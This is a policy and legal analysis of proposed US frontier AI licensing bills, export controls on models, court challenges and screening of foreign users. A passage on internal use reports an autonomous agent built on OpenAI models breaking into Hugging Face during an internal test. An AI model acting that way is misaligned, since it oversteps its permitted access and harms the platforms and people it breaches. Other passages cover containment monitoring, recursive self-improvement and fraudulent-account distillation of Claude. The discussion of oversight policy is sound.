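The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way the FDA regulates drugs. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing system, under which developers would need approval to release an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

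Their article compares MONITOR with two House bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system and would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess developers and their models.

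Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version of FRONTIER in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill uses "license" in yet another sense. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license the organizations that assess AI companies, rather than the models themselves. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk."

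The Ban Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would require companies to stop developing advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which the sponsors' summary, quoted by WLRN, defines as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that could dominate humans. TechRadar points out that computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so a regulator would have to decide how broadly a model must outperform people to be illegal.

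| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER | Ban Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft | Introduced in July; revised in November | Introduced; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| Who decides | New regulator in Commerce | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary (July version) | New Department of AI |
| Who checks the model | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organizations | The new department sets the requirements |
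| Rule for release | Illegal until approved | Testing against federal standards first; the secretary can block | Legal unless the government steps in | No advanced development until requirements exist; superintelligence never legal |
| Internal use | The approval requirement applies to release | Testing required first | The secretary could suspend development in an emergency (July version) | Covered, because the bill restricts development itself |

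The proposed penalties vary widely. The SAFE sponsors promise civil penalties, and their draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The July version of FRONTIER allowed civil or criminal penalties. Under the Sanders bill, the government could break up a company that violated the law, and its executives could go to prison for decades.

Legislators have tried to define frontier models in several ways. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains the July version of the bill, which sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations and counts any later substantial modification. Otherwise a company could stop its first run just below the threshold and finish training afterward. The definition covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," which seems to include a Chinese company that sells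 to Americans. But the heavier duties depend on how much a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI over the previous 36 months, which the Commerce Department would struggle to check for a company in China.

Spending and revenue tests spare small firms, but they can also miss new models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that took over $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test exempts a new model for its first months on the market, when people know least about it.

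A computing threshold avoids that problem but goes out of date. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an earlier testing bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could put it into effect. This would stop an administration from quietly extending the law to companies it dislikes. But Congress would have to act whenever the technology made the definition outdated, and it has yet to pass a major AI safety law.

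The bills have changed most in how they treat state law. FRONTIER as introduced would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of November 19 would override only weaker state laws, and Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills now overrides stronger ones. California could therefore still impose stricter requirements on a developer that had federal approval.

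### What the companies propose

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a federal agency modeled on aviation regulation. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded standards body like FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) said that the measures Anthropic had mostly supported until then, including transparency laws and export controls on chips, were "not enough." His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, proposed principles for a law. According to a Japanese-language summary in Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. A government agency or a government-authorized outside body would test the model and audit the company.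 Independent evaluators would work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could halt training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable or the model fell short of the safety standard for its level of ability.

This is closer to a veto than to a license, because the authorities have to step in to stop a model. But it is much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic was showing Congress in October, under which the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a judge. The draft would also have overridden certain state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they followed the AI rules.

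The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had sharply criticized the October draft, arguing in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seemed more afraid of enforcement against itself than of weak enforcement against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a "pretty reasonable" bill but thought it weaker than FRONTIER in some ways, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

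Anthropic has an interest in a licensing law. It lost its best products for more than two weeks under a power with no published criteria, so it would benefit from a law with clear criteria. It has also postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and a law could impose similar delays on its competitors. That would help Anthropic, but it is also a reasonable public-interest argument for legislation, since a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful ones.

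Hassabis's model is FINRA, which brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join and fund through fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay specialists more than the government does and revise its tests quickly. But FINRA has real power only because federal law makes membership nearly unavoidable for brokers. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked the body's verdict could leave. The leading developers, including Google, would also fund their own supervisor, which would give them a way to influence it.

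Bills that rely on independent verifiers raise a similar worry. Fathom, a group whose head wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers," endorsed FRONTIER in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. Competition might produce better tests, but it might also reward lenient verifiers. Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule is sensible, but an evaluator may still be lenient in order to win the next contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testers could be faster as well as more independent. It seems wasteful to build a private industry for so few customers.

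### Training, internal use or release

A license required only for release would not cover harm that a model causes during internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that the breach began during an internal test that used an unreleased model. A law like MONITOR would not yet have applied to that model if its approval requirement covers only release. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after the disclosure, has the same gap because it covers systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents that occur within structured testing.

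SAFE addresses this by also requiring tests before internal use. But testing a model means using it. If a developer needs approval before running a model, nobody can produce the evidence for that approval. If the law exempts testing, it also exempts the situation in which OpenAI's agent escaped. A workable law would allow testing before approval under conditions such as isolation from the internet, limited access to the weights, and monitoring that can stop an agent quickly. The company could give the model to its programmers or let it work on the next model only after the tests.

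Officials would also have to know what happens inside the company. An auditor who visits twice a year could easily miss an unapproved model that engineers have been using since the last visit. An evaluator who works there every day is much more likely to notice, which is the main argument for the permanent staff that SAFE and Amodei want. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors within the companies one of the most promising ideas, three months before he introduced MONITOR.

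Internal use also matters because a developer can use its newest model to improve the next one, and so on, with people doing less of the work each time. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build a better one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, and may be unwilling to wait longer while its rivals don't have to wait at all.

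SAFE takes a more flexible approach to the same problem. Hashim and colleagues quote language that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, make companies limit how fast capabilities grow and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight." They read this as giving CAISI enough authority to ban fully automated AI research. A fixed waiting period is easier to enforce because an inspector can check a date, whereas a limit on capability growth requires a measure that the company cannot easily game.

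A training license would apply earliest, before training begins, when the regulator has only forecasts of what the model will do. Permission to train should therefore depend mainly on the developer's security and containment plans, and the regulator should judge the model's abilities once there is a model to test. The Sanders bill stops all advanced development until the new department has written its rules, so it does not separate these two decisions.

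Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company as well as the model. Her proposed framework works like bank licensing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and each charter would need renewal after ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. A company license makes it easier to punish a pattern of dishonesty that no single model review would reveal. But it gives regulators little information about the company's next model, so Jayapal would also require federal approval of high-risk systems before release.

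### If the regulator does not answer

A licensing law also needs a rule for delayed decisions. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss review deadlines or appeals in their comparison, though these terms could matter as much to a developer as the safety standard. Suppose the law gives the regulator 30 days to decide and the regulator misses the deadline. If the law treats this as a denial, the developer loses sales, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. Treating it as an approval would avoid this, but a model could then go on sale before its review is finished.

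Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States if the regulator did not object in time. Congress changed the law that year so that a drug could not be sold until the regulator approved it. That suited medicines, because a useful drug still has value after a year's delay. A frontier model may have been overtaken by then, so under the same rule a slow regulator could in effect refuse it without giving a written reason.

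Whether the law should treat an agency's silence as approval or denial depends partly on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity," meaning that the agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it were understaffed, approval by default would let every model through, while denial by default would impose an unintended moratorium.

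If five labs each submitted a new model every two months, a licensing agency would have 30 reviews to do a year. About two or three would be under way at any time if each took 30 days (30 × 30 / 365 ≈ 2.5), or about seven if each took 90 days. A few strong teams could handle that workload, though minor updates and applications from foreign developers would add to it.

A compromise would make the effect of a missed deadline depend on the risk. A model only slightly more capable than one already approved could be approved automatically if the regulator hasn't responded after 30 days. The first model to cross a serious threshold, such as the ability to carry out major cyberattacks unaided, could require explicit approval. In that case, the regulator would have to give written reasons for any extension, and a court could order it to decide. The review period should start only when the application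 is complete, or developers could submit half the evidence and wait for the deadline.

Congress is considering a deadline of this sort for export licenses too. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports of advanced chips to China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution in that time; otherwise, the department could approve it. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would rarely stop an export that the White House supported.

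The fines also have to be large enough to deter a company from releasing a model without waiting for a license. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from the system, the minimum for the act to apply, would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. A company earning tens of billions might accept the same fine as a cost of business.

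### A political veto

A president who can withhold approval can punish a company for its politics. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Bullock, quoted by thezvi, says that strong rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers are the easiest provisions for a president who dislikes a particular AI company to abuse. Because he supports regulation, his warning deserves more weight than the same objection from a lobbyist.

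Proposals so far contain several safeguards. Anthropic's draft had the strictest, because a judge would make the decision. MONITOR and FRONTIER have outsiders assess the models, which would make it harder for the White House to order a failing grade. The SAFE sponsors describe their emergency power as targeted, for use in serious and immediate danger, and promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jayapal would fund her proposed authority from charter fees and have a bipartisan council of state attorneys general advise it.

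None of these fully solves the problem. MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER all place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter to Anthropic and serves at the president's pleasure. An independent test result is useful evidence for a developer in court, but it doesn't get the model released while the case continues. Requiring a judge's approval is the best protection against a spiteful decision, but it is too slow when a model is already attacking hospitals. One reasonable arrangement would let the secretary stop a model for a few days on his own authority and require a court order to extend the stop.

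The president already has some power over releases through the current secret review, which Conner calls a de facto licensing system. The objection tends to overlook this. A statute with written standards and a deadline would probably make political abuse harder than it is now, because a company could show a court that it had met the standards. A refusal based on the opinions in a model's output would also face First Amendment problems.

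But a licensing law would remove the government's existing export-control power over models only if it did so explicitly. Anthropic's draft barred every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The June order came from the Commerce Department itself and on its face restricted exports, so a future administration could argue that this provision would not cover a similar order. Unless Congress limits export controls on models the regulator has approved, a licensing law would give the executive a second way to block a model.

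### Prospects

The current Congress is very unlikely to pass any of the four bills before it ends in January. FRONTIER went from its first discussion draft to the July bill in seven weeks, a speed that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praises, but it then slowed down. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking, so SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor.

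Democrats will have more power in January but not enough to legislate alone. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and encouraged the industry to police itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts an uphill battle for Democrats, possibly with some help from skeptical Republicans.

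Democrats also disagree among themselves. Casar answered Amodei's essay by repeating that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee again, instead published a framework in October that calls for independent audits before release, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting another testing and audit bill. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

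Audits, incident reports and a narrow emergency power are therefore more likely to become law than a requirement that every frontier model wait for approval. New export controls on chips may pass sooner than either. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2, and members of both parties want to attach chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, which Congress hopes to pass by the end of the year.

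Even if SAFE passed, most of it would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, although the emergency power would start almost at once. If Trump signed it at the end of June 2027, most of its requirements would begin at the end of December 2028, three weeks before he leaves office.

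## Could either tool be struck down in court?

A developer could argue that the law does not authorize a restriction on its model, or that the Constitution forbids the restriction. Congress has made the statutory argument very hard to win against an export control. In a challenge to a licensing law, much would depend on how Congress wrote the statute.

### Suing the export control agency

Companies that dispute a federal agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires agencies to publish most proposed rules for comment and lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts almost everything BIS does under ECRA from both provisions. The two exceptions concern penalties, so a company gets an APA hearing only after BIS accuses it of breaking the rules. The previous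 export statute had a similar exemption. An appendix published by the National Academies argued that courts should review more of these decisions, as long as they avoided political questions, but Congress kept the exemption in 2018.

A company can still ask a court to find that BIS acted "ultra vires," or beyond its legal powers. A 2022 case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, shows how little this helps. BIS had concluded that Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, used forced labor, and had put it on the Entity List of foreign parties that generally can't receive American exports. Esquel disputed the finding and argued that ECRA authorized the list for threats such as weapons programs and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses.

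Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), rejected the argument. To win, a company must show that Congress has not expressly ruled out the review it wants, that it has no other way to bring its claim, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory." An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough. Katsas repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass." Esquel could not identify any prohibition on human rights listings, and ECRA lets the commerce secretary take any other action that is necessary to carry out the statute and not otherwise illegal. The court also applied further deference because the statute concerns foreign policy and national security.

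This reasoning would help the government defend even the weakest part of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, its use of a regulation on military intelligence services to restrict every foreigner. Just Security points out that BIS normally uses is-informed letters for exports to particular customers. But Katsas doubted that a company could use ultra vires review at all to challenge an agency for breaking its own regulations. He also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the relevant part of ECRA. Citing the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that BIS lacks power over remote use may therefore not help much in court.

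A challenge based on the word "export" is stronger, because ECRA itself defines the term. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS's deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The possibility of distillation likewise seems a weak reason to treat a chatbot's answers as a release of the model. BIS also explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

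A developer with these arguments would have a good chance under ordinary review, but under *Esquel* it would have to show that BIS's reading was so extreme that BIS had practically no jurisdiction.

Ordinary review might not be enough either when the government cites national security. On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That case arose under a different statute, which allows judicial review. Katsas again wrote the opinion, which found that the defense secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The case concerned what the Pentagon buys, and a government has more freedom over its own purchases than it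 does to stop a private company from selling to others.

### The Legion lawsuit

An Anthropic customer, not Anthropic itself, challenged the June letter. Legion LegalTech of San Jose makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 the company filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in federal court in Washington, naming Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among the defendants.

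MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the letter exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions statute. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered cloud access to a model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It asked the court to cancel the order and to block it in the meantime with a preliminary injunction.

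ECRA's exemption from the APA would have been an obstacle to the APA claim. In the sanctions claim, Legion argued that Fable was covered by a provision that protects "informational materials," such as books and films, from government control. But that provision limits the sanctions statute, and the letter relied on ECRA, which has no equivalent. Legion's best chance was therefore probably to show that the letter exceeded the authority ECRA grants, under the demanding *Esquel* test.

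Legion had a stronger case on harm, which a court also considers before granting an injunction. It said the loss of Fable was "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a company can't recover ground it loses while its competitors keep working, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion also stressed in its complaint that Anthropic had acted under threat of enforcement, anticipating the defense that the letter covered only foreigners and Anthropic had chosen to cut off Americans as well. That defense would not have worked against the Canadian developers, whom the letter covered directly.

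Legion dropped the case after access returned, and no judge ruled on its arguments. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers says the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so lifting a control can end a case. Courts sometimes let a case continue if the defendant could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls. But a small company that has its model back has little reason to keep paying lawyers to settle a principle. Legion filed 11 days into a control that lasted 18. The government could avoid a ruling on remote access by keeping its controls short, even if all its arguments on the issue would fail in court.

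### Is a model speech?

ECRA's exemption is less of an obstacle to constitutional claims, because courts won't read a statute as barring them unless Congress made that intent clear. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of strong encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government required a license. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999 and found the license rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and denied applicants meaningful review in court. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules,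 and the rehearing never produced a decision.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent, though only in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

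The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which brought the Bernstein case, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. The comparison works well for the code that trains a model, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects because engineers write and discuss it. They doubt it protects the weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody discusses one by one.

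That seems right for weights on a company's private server. It is less convincing for open weights, which researchers often publish so that others can study them. The government could still win, though. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was partly expressive but upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

A model's answers look much more like speech, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as the speech of the person using the model. The Supreme Court has also protected the right to receive speech. In 1965 it struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. The law on chatbots is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let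 the chatbot's company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

A First Amendment challenge to limits on remote access would depend on who sues. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a company in Nairobi could not bring one. An American user could, and so could a foreign engineer living in San Francisco. An American developer might also claim a right to speak to foreign readers, but it would first have to persuade a judge that running a model for customers is speech.

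If a court finds that a restriction affects speech, it must then decide how closely to examine the restriction. A restriction aimed at particular subjects, such as a rule against explaining how to make a pathogen, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few restrictions pass that test. A restriction aimed mainly at function, such as a rule against models that can break into computer networks, faces an easier test.

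The government has often won such cases, particularly when security was involved. In 2008 a judge in Arizona upheld an indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although he argued that code was speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful skills to terrorist groups without requiring proof of a coming attack. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would support limits on models that could help people make biological weapons. A ban on foreigners using Fable for any purpose is much harder to call narrow. The lack of judicial review, which protects BIS in a case like *Esquel*, would also count against the agency here, as it did in the Ninth Circuit.

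### How a licensing law could survive

No existing agency could start licensing frontier models on its own authority. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court used against a climate rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a matter. A statute would solve this problem, but developers could then challenge both the statute and how the regulator applied it.

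Their broadest argument would be that the law is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts almost never allow the government to stop the press from publishing. In 1979, a judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Courts apply a somewhat easier test to licensing systems, drawn mainly from a 1965 film censorship case. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a system needs. The table compares these safeguards with what export licensing provides and what a new law could provide.

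| Safeguard | Export license for a model | What a licensing law could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Broad security and foreign policy grounds | Published tests and pass marks |
| Prompt decision | 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president | A short deadline, with limited extensions |
| Judicial review | APA review barred | A fast appeal |
| Government must justify refusal | Exporter must seek permission | Government must defend a refusal in court with evidence |

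The last safeguard conflicts with the FDA's approach, under which the company must prove its product is safe. Judges accept this for medicines because a pill is not speech. An AI law could still require the developer to run the tests and submit the results, as long as the government had to justify a refusal if the developer sued. The deadline matters because a regulator that never answers can block a model without giving a court any decision to review.

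A court might instead see the safety tests as neutral about the content of a model's output. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large park events without most of these safeguards. It still required adequate standards and effective review in court, so published criteria and a right to appeal would help a licensing law under either approach.

Vagueness is a separate objection. Due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts are stricter when a law carries criminal penalties or affects speech. A threshold of 10^26 training operations gives plenty of notice, but a ban on "unacceptable risk" gives very little unless the regulator explains the term. The classified benchmark in the current voluntary review would be hard to defend as the test for a mandatory license.

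Developers could also challenge individual license refusals as arbitrary, assuming that Congress left the new regulator under the APA. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained the decision. A regulator that approved one model and rejected a rival with the same test results would have a similar problem. Published criteria would make such a refusal easier to expose and would help an honest regulator show that it had treated everyone alike. But a developer that wins usually gets a new decision from the agency rather than a license, and its model may be out of date by then, so it needs a fast appeal.

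A developer's claim to a license also depends on how the law is worded. If the law says that the regulator "shall" approve any model that passes, a developer whose model passes has a legal entitlement to the license, which the government can't take away without fair procedures. If the law says only that the regulator "may" approve the model, the developer's claim is much weaker.

These protections take time, and Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking will be too slow for AI. The APA already lets agencies skip public comment in emergencies and on military or foreign affairs, and Congress could also exempt the regulator from White House review of its rules. Removing judicial review to save time would be a mistake, because it would recreate the defect the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules.

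### The end of deference to agencies

For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

If Congress required a license for "release" and an AI regulator decided that the word included internal use, a judge would not have to accept that reading. Congress can still explicitly let the regulator make some choices, such as whether to raise the computing threshold. Judges would also still give weight to the regulator's technical findings, such as whether a test shows that a model is dangerous. But a law intended to cover internal use, open weights or fine-tuned versions should mention them.

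*Loper Bright* weakens export controls much less, because the Court based its decision on the APA, from which Congress exempted BIS. *Esquel* had already made clear that ultra vires review was more favorable to the government than *Chevron*. In 2025, a year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court repeated the "Hail Mary" line when it rejected Texas's ultra vires challenge to a license for storing nuclear waste.

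The decision would matter more if the government prosecuted a developer for ignoring a letter, because a judge would then have to decide, without deferring to BIS, whether remote access was an export. But few executives would let their company risk a conviction to get that ruling.

### Which tool is legally stronger?

Export controls are easier to defend in court today because no statute authorizes AI licensing. They are most defensible when they cover the transfer of private weights, which Rozenshtein calls the "cleanest fit" for export law. A control on remote access is legally doubtful, but a developer would struggle to get a court to overturn it quickly.

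Under a well-drafted licensing statute, the government could openly restrict domestic use of closed models and would no longer need to call a conversation with a chatbot an export. It would probably face more lawsuits than BIS does, because developers would have better ways to sue, but it would also have better legal defenses. Congress could also strengthen export control by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

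Open weights would remain the hardest case for a licensing law. A researcher who wanted to publish a model for others to study could compare herself to Bernstein, and the government would need good evidence that her model was dangerous.

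## Can a government keep foreigners from using a controlled model?

An export control that holds up in court can still fail to keep foreigners from using the model. Foreigners can open accounts under false names, take a job with the developer, steal the weights, or train their own model on the controlled model's answers. They can also download a Chinese model instead of using the American one.

### Ordinary accounts

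A provider can check where a customer connects from and how they pay, and can demand identity documents. Location checks cost little to run, and Anthropic's block on China relies on them. The company also refuses to sell access to its Claude models to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

But a user's location and payment details don't show nationality. A provider can't use them to tell a Canadian engineer in San Francisco with an American bank card from her American neighbor, which is why Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June.

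Checking documents would mostly solve this problem for individual customers. About half of Americans have no passport, though, and an ordinary driver's license doesn't prove citizenship. The provider would also have to accept green cards and refugee papers, because export law treats people who hold them like citizens. If each check cost $2 and a model had 50 million users, screening them all would cost $100 million, which a leading developer could afford. The developer would probably lose more money from customers who refused to upload a passport.

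The provider would also hold a huge store of identity documents, which criminals would want. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thieves who took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from one technology company.

Business customers are harder to screen than individuals because the provider often doesn't know who is using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a control can reach any internal tool or automated agent that passes prompts to the model. If a bank in Chicago builds a model into its programming software, only the bank knows which of its programmers are foreign, so it would have to screen them itself and vouch for the result. A bank could do this, but a small company whose app has a million anonymous users probably couldn't.

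Anthropic currently requires proof of identity only when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In September 2026, three US security agencies urged AI companies to verify identities more strictly, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Resellers weaken all of these checks. In February, Anthropic reported that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one the company banned. Some resellers use credentials they steal from real companies, so a document check at sign-up would not catch them. Blocking China by location doesn't help much either. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

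Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic and presented Claude's answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes probably belonged to the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. If Anthropic is right, he didn't know he was using a restricted American model, and no check on the account holder would have revealed him.

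The same report describes the kind of user the June export control was meant to stop. A Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic connects to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, used Claude in operations against more than 20 organizations, including Ukrainian and other European government bodies. Anthropic does not support accounts in Russia.

A short list of approved customers seems to work much better. A provider with 200 customers can call each of them. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or its preview version, neither of which it offers to the public. But copying is only one kind of misuse, and the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos anyway.

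### Foreign employees

The June letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. A developer can easily identify them. When an American company sponsors a foreign engineer for an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, it already has to certify whether the engineer will need an export license for the technology involved. The company can then block the engineer's access to certain files and log any attempt to open them.

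It has to apply such checks carefully. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department complaint that it had made unfair demands of some immigrants, including permanent residents, during export checks.

Excluding foreign researchers would hurt American AI, which depends on them. In 2022, according to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many have since become permanent residents or citizens, so an export rule would not affect them, but it would affect their newer colleagues.

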